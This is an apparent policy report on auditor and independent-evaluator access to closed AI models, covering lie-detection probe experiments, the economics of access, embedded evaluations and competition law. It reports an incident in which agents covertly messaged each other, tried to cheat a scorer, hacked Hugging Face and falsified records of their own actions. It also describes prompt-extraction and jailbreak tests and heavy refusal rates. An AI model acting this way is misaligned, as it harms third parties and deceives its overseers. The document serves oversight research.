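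Better access can reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) considers an auditor who checks statistics that a model's owner has claimed. To detect a gap of size g between the claimed and true values, an auditor with black-box access needs a number of samples proportional to 1/g². An auditor who can also choose the random inputs to the program that generates the test cases needs only about 1/g. For a gap of 1%, ignoring constant factors, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000.

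The same paper describes a less demanding arrangement for a developer with many customers. The parties publicly select one large sample, the developer evaluates it once, and each later auditor verifies the claimed results with about 1/g evaluations. Helping one more rival would then take the developer very little extra work. However, the sample would have to resemble the deployer's own use, or the audit would not measure how the model behaves in that use.

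Reasoning traces, the text a model generates to work through a problem before answering, can change what a tester concludes from a failure. When OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's models, it gave Claude Opus 4 a password to protect, then asked it to repeat all its instructions. The model's trace identified the request as an attack and concluded that the reply should be empty, but the model revealed the password anyway. A tester who saw only the final text might have assumed that the model had failed to detect the attack, and tried to fix its detection instead of the actual fault.

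Reasoning traces may become less useful even if no developer withholds them. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that OpenAI says the change was unintentional.

Developers also need to keep their documentation correct. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after the date on the Astra report, OpenAI corrected the model's published results on HealthBench, a set of health tests, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. In the meantime, a company selling a medical product built on Astra could have quoted the wrong figures to hospitals. OpenAI recorded the correction in a public change log, which is the sort of notice deployers need.

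Some deployers can also start testing earlier than others. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got Astra first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes an executive at the legal AI company Harvey on the company's "early testing" of the model. Cursor, which had no direct supply of Astra until December, would have had to start about three months later. Early testers get a head start on their audits, although choosing early testers is normal and a developer may pick those whose feedback is most useful.

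### How far queries can replace access

How much a deployer loses when a developer withholds one of these things depends on what the deployer can use instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by varying three resources together: how much of a model the auditor can see, how many queries it can make, and how much computing power it has. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the auditing task, and used its number of parameters (adjustable values) to represent computing power. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and looked for combinations that produced equally good audits.

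| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's question | How much do predictions differ, on average, between two groups? | Does the reported response belong to this query or to another one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Access, from least to most | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, then hidden layers at six depths |
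| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier here is a program that sorts cases into two classes, as a bank might when it approves or rejects loans. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. The auditor saw the layer nearest the output first, then moved back through the earlier layers.

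More access hardly improved the fairness estimates. It reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes had at least 10,000 parameters. The small effect of access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs.

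In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer ran the model on a different input and passed off the result as the answer to the auditor's query. Goyal and colleagues chose a substitute input that reversed the model's prediction but left its confidence about the same. They scored the probe by how often it rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

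With only the prediction, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters it had. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, so even full access averaged only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, mainly when the auditor also had deeper access.

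The third task is closest to a deployer's problem because it uses language models. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. Users asked whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is a city, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive by giving a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and reply but not the instruction.

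The table gives average scores across the four models with the largest probe.

| What the auditor can see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

More queries make up for only part of the missing access. An auditor without access to hidden layers scored about 0.17 higher with 3,000 transcripts than with 100. But an auditor with text and probabilities from 3,000 transcripts still scored slightly lower than an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer.

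The results behind these averages differ widely between models. On Mistral, the auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.88, against 0.85 for the auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The two tied at 0.93 on Gemma, and the auditor with the hidden layer led by 0.98 to 0.88 on Qwen. Nobody could know in advance which of these models a closed model would resemble, so an access rule designed around one model may not suit another.

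More computing power made little difference. A probe 25 times larger improved the score by at most 0.035. Goyal and colleagues needed only 2.4 hours of GPU time to extract the internal signals of all four models for the main test. An auditor could easily supply that much computing power, but could not extract the signals without access to the weights.

These scores greatly overstate how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of lies. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on models that falsely denied knowing something, deliberately chose a wrong answer, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On deliberately wrong answers, the probes did no better than guessing for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47).

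More training data could even make an auditor with full access worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. The average score with full access was 0.695 after 100 transcripts, 0.701 after 300 and 0.668 after 3,000, while auditors without access to hidden layers kept improving. The score probably fell because the probe had learned details specific to the lies in its training data, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

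The experiments are also limited because the classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, and the third task used open models and benchmark conversations. Another method might achieve higher scores with the same resources, so these scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

### What an API customer can and cannot audit

Casper and colleagues had already taken a stricter view in 2024, arguing in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor needs more than inputs and outputs. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues that supports this view. A team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to the API did not. Goyal and colleagues also cite research in which deception detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those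 without it.

Their own results suggest that the answer depends on what the auditor is looking for. A bank that wants to know whether its assistant treats two groups of applicants alike can probably find out through an API, provided it can send enough queries. Deception is harder to detect this way. If a deployer had 3,000 transcripts and could see only the text, its detector would misrank about one in seven pairs of lying and honest replies. With access to one hidden layer, it would misrank about one in 50. With either kind of access, the deployer would do much worse on kinds of lie it had not prepared for.

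The manipulation result is probably too pessimistic for language models. An auditor can infer almost nothing about an input from a yes-or-no prediction, but can usually tell from a long reply which question it answers. A developer could still deceive an auditor by serving a safer version of the model whenever it recognises a test. A deployer can make this harder by mixing test requests with ordinary customer traffic.

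A developer that withholds access to a model's hidden layers can also limit the main substitute, transcripts. A rival without that access needs far more of them and has to buy them from the developer, at the developer's price and within its usage limits. Computing power is the only one of the three resources the rival can get elsewhere, and it helps least in detecting lies.

In the lie tests, the first hidden layer added 0.13 on average to the score for moderately sized probes, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. As a compromise, a developer worried about its secrets could run a detector on that layer on its own servers and return only the detector's scores. This would not satisfy an auditor who distrusts the developer, but it would give the deployer much better evidence than text alone. It also makes secrecy a weaker reason for refusing all internal access.

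### Why withholding evidence can pay when a cut-off does not

Suppose a rival has 1,000 customers, and 300 of them will not buy without audit evidence. The margins are again u = $8 and d = $12. If the developer withholds the evidence, the 300 leave the rival and 60% of them (180) move to the developer. The developer loses 300 × $8 = $2,400 and gains 180 × ($8 + $12) = $3,600, so it is $1,200 better off.

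A full cut-off also affects the other 700 customers. If 70 of them move to the developer, overall diversion is 250 out of 1,000, or 25%.

| Customers | Move to the developer | Margin lost | Margin gained | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 who need evidence | 180 | $2,400 | $3,600 | +$1,200 |
| 700 who do not | 70 | $5,600 | $1,400 | −$4,200 |
| All 1,000 | 250 | $8,000 | $5,000 | −$3,000 |

The break-even diversion ratio is 40% in both cases. Withholding evidence is profitable because it drives away only the customers who are likely to switch to the developer, while the rival keeps paying the developer for the other 700. Customers who need evidence have fewer products to choose from, so more of them might switch to the developer.

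This result depends most on the assumption that the rival cannot get the evidence from another model's supplier. A large coding tool could serve the 300 customers with a different model whose developer would provide the evidence. If it kept half of them, 150 would leave and 90 of those would go to the refusing developer, which would gain $1,800 but lose $2,400. Withholding becomes unprofitable once the rival can keep more than a third of the 300. Cursor could probably do this if another supplier cooperated, but a small company that has built its product around one model probably could not.

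The example also assumes that the developer can give customers convincing evidence about its own product, that the other 700 do not care, and that other API customers do not lose trust in the developer. Nobody has published figures for how many buyers insist on an audit. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, OpenAI and Anthropic said testing each other's models would help businesses choose between them, so the developers at least expect safety evidence to affect sales.

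The result changes when the developer's servers are full and other buyers are waiting to pay the same $8, because then only the $12 from each customer who switches counts. Withholding evidence brings in 180 × $12 = $2,160 and a full cut-off brings in 250 × $12 = $3,000, so the developer would prefer to cut the rival off, rather than withhold evidence as it would with idle servers.

The developer could sell audit access instead of denying it, as a Chicago School economist would point out. Denying access is worth $1,200 to the developer, or $4 for each of the 300 customers. If the rival earns more than $4 on each of them, it could pay the developer more than $1,200 for access and both would gain. Some developers may well charge for this kind of access. But the two firms might disagree about what it is worth, particularly before anyone knows what the audit will find. The developer may also worry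 that the rival will use detailed knowledge of the model's weaknesses in its advertising, or to build a competing model.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2025

The nearest real case is almost the reverse of denying a rival access only for safety audits. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic announced on 1 August 2025 that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5, and its terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing products. But a spokesperson promised OpenAI continued access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which relies on reporting by WIRED.

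Anthropic said it would stop the commercial use and keep the audit access. Its promise, made to a reporter, leaves open how many requests OpenAI could make and who would decide whether a test was about safety. That decision could be difficult, because a test of how Claude responds to a suicidal user measures Claude's safety and also shows OpenAI where its own model needs to improve. According to The Decoder, OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on self-harm and defamation as well as on coding and creative writing. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the access as serving industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements.

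On 27 August the two companies published tests of each other's models, as OpenAI's report and Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* both confirm. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* (Crouse, 2025), the testing took place in early summer, before Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access. The exchange shows that competitors can test each other's models, but because of its timing it is not evidence that Anthropic's exception worked in practice.

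OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and learned things a deployer would want to know before choosing a model. The Claude models followed their standing instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided some errors but made them less useful.

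An ordinary API customer could not have repeated the exercise exactly, because both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI also warned against exact comparisons, since it knew its own models better and had different access to them. In one set of tests, OpenAI reused attacks that people had found while working with other models. Such attacks can miss weaknesses that only the model being tested has. A deployer that changes suppliers faces the same problem, so it needs permission to look for new attacks.

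The two developers could also each offer the other a frontier model to test. A deployer has no such model, so it would have to rely on its value as a customer, which matters less to a developer that hopes to win the deployer's users for itself.

None of the published accounts of Windsurf, xAI, Cursor or OpenAI's loss of Claude describes a developer that kept selling its model to a rival deployer while denying it audit access. Selective denial is therefore plausible but has no documented example. Such cases would be hard for outsiders to detect, though, because the refusal might look like a standard contract term and a deployer that could not audit its product would have little reason to tell its customers.

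## Independent evaluators: who gets in, what they may test and what they may publish

Publishing findings is the point of an independent evaluator's work, so evaluators have more reason than deployers to complain publicly when a developer restricts them. A developer that turns an evaluator away is probably worried about a damaging finding, the regulation that might follow, or a leak of its secrets, since the refusal wins it no customers.

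### The same control without a rival

No rival loses its supply here, so economists would not call this vertical foreclosure. The argument that it is still an abuse of the same control has four premises:

1. Nobody outside the developer can test a closed model in depth without the developer's permission.
2. Governments, deployers and the public need to know how dangerous the model is, and most of them cannot find out for themselves.
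3. The developer gains or loses by what the tests show, so it is not a neutral judge of who should run them.
4. A developer that keeps out tests because it fears the results leaves these people with no other source for the information.

If all four hold, the developer is using its control over access to protect itself in a way that harms others, which is also what a supplier is accused of when it forecloses a rival.

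The foreclosure argument is in one respect stronger for evaluators than for rival deployers, because evaluators can't substitute one model for another. A coding tool that loses access to Claude can offer Gemini instead, but testing Gemini doesn't show whether Claude is dangerous. Every developer is the only possible supplier of access to its own closed model, even if it has 1% of the market.

A developer's motive for refusing an evaluator is harder to establish. It may refuse because the evaluator has poor security or weak methods, or because the engineers who would have to help are busy. Some of the comparisons that expose a pretext for refusing rivals also help here, including whether the developer admits other outsiders who pose the same security risk, whether it objected before the evaluator published something critical, and whether a milder measure would have protected its secrets.

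The economics of foreclosure offers little help beyond this. An evaluator has no customers who could switch to the developer, so there is no diversion ratio to estimate. The developer often loses no margin by refusing access, because it supplies that access free. Competition authorities would also struggle with the last step of their procedure, assessing how the refusal affects competition, because the main loss is information about risk.

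Whether a developer allows an outside test can depend on whether it can block a bad report. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that the test will find something that costs it $50 million, and expects a clean report to bring in $4 million of new business. If the evaluator can publish whatever it finds, the developer's expected loss is $1.4 million (0.9 × $4 million − 0.1 × $50 million), so it will refuse unless the suspicion raised by refusing would cost it more than that. If the developer can block a bad report, the same test is worth $3.6 million to it, and it will invite the evaluator in.

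These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a developer might welcome evaluators and then bargain hard over publication. Buyers who know about the veto will trust a clean report less, so the report won't be worth the full $4 million. A confidential test can still help, because the developer learns about the fault and can repair it.

### Permission and invitation

Researchers can test a commercial model without being invited, but they risk breaking the developer's terms of service. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues on researchers who risked losing access or facing legal threats for probing models. Longpre and colleagues called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. It is hard to know how much research such terms prevent, because a researcher who decides not to run a test leaves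 no record of that decision.

Automatic filters can stop a test even when nobody objects to it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate an incident in which its agents had hacked another company. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help them read the evidence, but its anti-hacking filters interfered with their work until OpenAI gave them a version without those filters. An uninvited researcher would have been much less likely to get the filters removed.

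Outsiders get the deepest access only when a developer invites them to carry out an embedded evaluation, in which they work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside tests have used an API, from which evaluators can learn how a model answers but very little about how its developer uses and supervises it internally. An embedded evaluator can check whether the software that monitors internal AI agents detects misbehaviour, and whether anyone acts on its warnings. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

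METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Finding them through an API would have been very hard.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing embedded evaluation, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

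Anthropic chose all of these organisations itself. Its announcement sets a standard that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet this standard because Anthropic pays for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted the problem when it announced the arrangement in September and said that pooled or government funding would be better. The payment is less worrying than it first looks because a large consulting firm could survive losing one client more easily than a small evaluator could.

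METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it still has critics. One of them, the blogger SE Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because it has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

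Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges's best point is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Doing so after such a public promise would be embarrassing, which may be enough to protect METR through an ordinary disagreement. It is much less certain that this would protect METR after a finding that threatened a major release.

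### Six days inside OpenAI

The hacking investigation shows in detail how a developer's terms can shape an inquiry. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages on an internal system. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they began looking for a way to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to find clues about how the scorer worked.

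METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had agreed to a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August.

The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

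The researchers were not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had broken into its systems, or whether its own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The agreed period ended on 13 July, when the attack on Hugging Face stopped. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July.

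A regulator would probably have prioritized several of the excluded questions. Because of the agreed scope, the evaluators gave a thorough account of what the agents did but covered almost nothing about whether OpenAI should have stopped them. Still, three people could not have answered every question in the two days originally planned, and OpenAI was still conducting its own investigation.

The researchers also could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. If so, OpenAI treated the outsiders no worse than its staff, and locking away a dangerous model is sensible. But without access, nobody outside the company could test an explanation by giving the model a similar task and watching what it did.

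The access OpenAI gave them improved a great deal over the three visits. The team began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample is good for reconstructing the attack but poor for judging how many agents saw the message board and stayed out of it. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The researchers used about $400,000 of free credits, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that were too long for people, and they warn that these agents often made mistakes.

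OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

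OpenAI also had influence beyond its formal rights. METR wrote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls on drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. The same pressure would exist under any contract that lets the developer decide whether to invite the evaluator again.

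The report was still critical. It disclosed that agents had learned to falsify records of their own actions and that about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. It runs to 91 pages, compared with 37 for the account OpenAI published the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. It probably did for openness after an incident, but developers will find it easy to accept a precedent that lets them help write the questions and delete anything confidential.

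### Who decides what appears in print

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in a Reuters investigation, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The companies feared that the findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded staff would carry what they learned to rivals.

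The two people told Reuters that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said the account did not fit all of its work, because evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said firms new to its models must let it review and approve what they write until they have more experience. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually cuts confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large.

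Anonymous sources made the claims about the talks, but both companies partly confirmed them in their replies by describing some control over publication. Anthropic has a fair reason to check the work of a firm new to its models, because an evaluator can easily mistake a flaw in its own test for a flaw in the model. But Anthropic could address that concern by publishing a reply next to the report, and a right of approval gives it much more power than a right to reply would. The right of approval also applies to the evaluators with the least bargaining power.

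Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced the METR arrangement. Boero reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. If both reports are accurate, how freely METR can publish depends on how the agreement defines "sensitive".

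The definition is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. A competitor would like to know how much computing power Anthropic is using to train its next model, and so would anyone trying to estimate how capable and dangerous that model will be. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such overlaps lead to arguments and redactions.

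Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer sees the report before publication and can remove sensitive information, under a narrow definition agreed in advance. The evaluator controls everything else and states whether the cuts affected its conclusions. METR already made such a statement at the front of the OpenAI report. The statement is useful mainly when the two sides disagree. If the evaluator can't honestly say that nothing important is missing, it has to say so, and readers learn that there is a gap even if they don't learn what was removed.

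### A refusal that began with a government

Parties other than the developer sometimes decide to shut an evaluator out. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models before release since 2023, with their developers' voluntary cooperation. On 9 September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to the institute. Anthropic had released the model only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

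*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave a fuller explanation two weeks later. Citing Politico, it reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. By then Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

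According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that is good at hacking may find weaknesses in government systems, which would justify a short delay. Security is a weaker reason for holding back a model that companies are already selling, because attackers may be able to use it too.

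A senior official also told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". If so, the policy may also explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic declined to comment. The record contains no evidence that either company wanted to avoid a British test.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had lifted the restriction and that developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, treats the change as a softer American stance on international safety work.

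Even so, the world's best-funded government evaluator had lost early access to at least one frontier model because of a request. That request apparently had no legal force in Britain or, as far as the reports show, in the United States, but the institute had no contract or statute to rely on. Voluntary access had worked well for three years while the developers and their government were both willing to provide it.

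### Reserving the evaluators

Reuters reported, citing one source, that the developers and evaluators were discussing a rule that would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Neither company has announced such a rule. If adopted, it would also affect companies that were not part of the talks, because a rival that needed an audit could find that a competitor had already reserved the people who could do it. Foreclosure theory would apply here too. Krattenmaker and Salop's question about raising rivals' costs fits this case well, except that the developer would be buying scarce labour instead of selling model access.

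The danger grows once audits are compulsory. Illinois has passed a law requiring large frontier developers to be audited every year, and hospitals or banks could write the same requirement into their contracts with deployers. A company that cannot find a qualified auditor would then be unable to sell its product, even if the product is safe.

Suppose eight qualified evaluation firms each have three teams, and each team can serve one client. Ten companies need an audit. The three largest each hire two firms, and the other seven need one each. These hypothetical numbers only illustrate how the terms interact.

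| Terms of the contracts | Firms open to the seven smaller companies | Smaller companies that get an audit |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusivity | 8 | 7 |
| The ban covers only the team inside the developer | 8 | 7 |
| The three largest companies bind whole firms | 2 | 6 |
| The same, and two of the three hire an extra firm each | 0 | 0 |
| All ten companies bind whole firms | 2 | 2 |

There are 24 teams for 13 jobs, so a shortage appears only because exclusivity forces a firm with one team at a large developer to leave its other two idle. This can happen without any developer intending it, since each might ask for exclusivity only to protect its own secrets.

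The effect of a ban on METR's work would depend on whom it covered. METR was inside Anthropic in March, inside OpenAI in July and August, and back at Anthropic by October. A ban on simultaneous work would have allowed that sequence if each job had ended before the next began, but Amodei has promised ongoing access, which has no end date. METR could not investigate another incident at OpenAI while it had six staff at Anthropic if the ban covered the whole organisation. If it covered only those six, METR could send other people, provided it had enough of them.

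A Chicago School economist would object that the developer has to pay for exclusivity. In the example, a firm that signs an exclusive contract gives up two other clients. If each is worth $1 million, the developer should have to pay the firm an extra $2 million, and it would do so only if exclusivity were worth at least that much. This objection is strong where evaluators work for money, but less convincing for an organisation such as METR, which takes no fee and mainly wants access. The developer can offer such an evaluator deeper access in return for exclusivity and pay nothing extra.

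New evaluators will also enter the market if the work pays well, as Accenture has. But they need time to learn how frontier models behave before anyone should rely on them, which is the premise behind Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms. A year-long shortage of evaluators could still seriously harm a small company with an audit deadline.

The largest developers can also test each other's models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, but smaller companies lack this option. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a deal.

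### Confidentiality and the example of auditors

Developers have a serious reason to want some limits on evaluators, since even an honest one may carry knowledge to a competitor. Someone who works inside a developer for months will learn things unrelated to the evaluation, such as which training methods failed. Charnock and colleagues accept that embedding evaluators creates more of this risk than remote testing does. They suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them physically apart from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a cooling-off period before they work elsewhere.

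The cooling-off period uses up more capacity than the other measures. A team that spends twelve months at one developer and then has to wait three months before its next placement loses a fifth of its working time. That loss matters when evaluators are scarce, but it is far smaller than the loss from idling two-thirds of a firm.

Financial auditing has long had the same problem. A few large accounting firms audit companies that compete with one another, and rely on separate teams and duties of confidentiality to keep each client's secrets from the others. The independence rules mostly concern ties between the auditor and the company it audits. Gyges uses this comparison to criticize METR, pointing out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the audited company.

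The comparison with accountants therefore supports strict rules on shareholdings, fees and personal relationships, but gives little support to a ban on serving two competitors. The comparison is inexact because an embedded evaluator may see how to build the product, which is worth much more to a competitor than most of what an accountant sees. A developer could reasonably insist that the same person not move straight to a rival. Extending that restriction to the evaluator's whole firm would need a better reason, such as evidence that its teams could not keep secrets from each other.

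### Who is able to evaluate at all

Many organisations could not test a frontier model on their own even if every developer gave them access. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint testing exercises by government AI safety institutes. They distinguished design authority, which means deciding what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs.

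Kenya's institute took part in a 2025 exercise on AI agents. Its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, and shared credit for the report. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no public record of Kenya running any of the models. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

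Across these cases, evaluators who designed the test but did not control the infrastructure had partial independence at most. Some of the African projects contributed data and language skills to evaluations that other groups had designed. Others led the design but needed borrowed resources to run or repeat the tests. The study covers only twelve projects and relies on published documents, so it may miss undocumented work. The result also follows partly from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as a condition of independence.

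Their distinction also applies to well-known evaluators. Adan and colleagues treat free credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them, and METR's $400,000 of OpenAI credits were of this kind. They also cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could put their future access at risk, even if nobody censors them. METR's admission about its drafting decisions is an example of this pressure, even though METR takes no fee.

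Evaluators need both access to a model and the resources to test it. Britain's institute had the money and staff to test Mythos 5.1 but did not have access to it. An institute like Kenya's might get access and still be unable to afford the tests, so a right of access would mostly benefit evaluators that are already well funded.

### What companies do with the findings

Refusing access does less harm if developers ignore evaluators' findings anyway. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. The researchers judged 179 of the 211 to be significant risks, then checked whether the company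 had responded publicly.

They found no specific and proportionate response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The 86% would therefore include faults that a developer repaired quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so the true share of ignored findings must be lower, perhaps much lower. Developers have some reason to stay quiet, since attackers can use a detailed announcement to work out what to try on models that haven't been repaired.

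Governments rarely acted on the adverse findings either. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, and only one case involved binding action. A finding can also matter in ways this method would miss, for example when a hospital reads a report and buys a different model.

The METR assessment in March found vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, but developers mostly decide for themselves whether to act on what outside evaluators find. This may be one reason they have been willing to invite evaluators in, since a finding they are free to ignore does them little harm beyond bad publicity. If governments required a response to every serious finding, developers would have more to lose from each test, and so a stronger incentive to refuse access wherever they were still free to do so.

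## Competition law on refusing access to a model

In the United States, a developer may lawfully refuse most requests for access to its model. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), a case about a soap maker that would not sell to shops that undercut its resale prices, the Supreme Court set out the general rule that a company may choose its own customers if it is not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* treats liability for refusing to supply another company, known as a refusal to deal, as an exception to that freedom.

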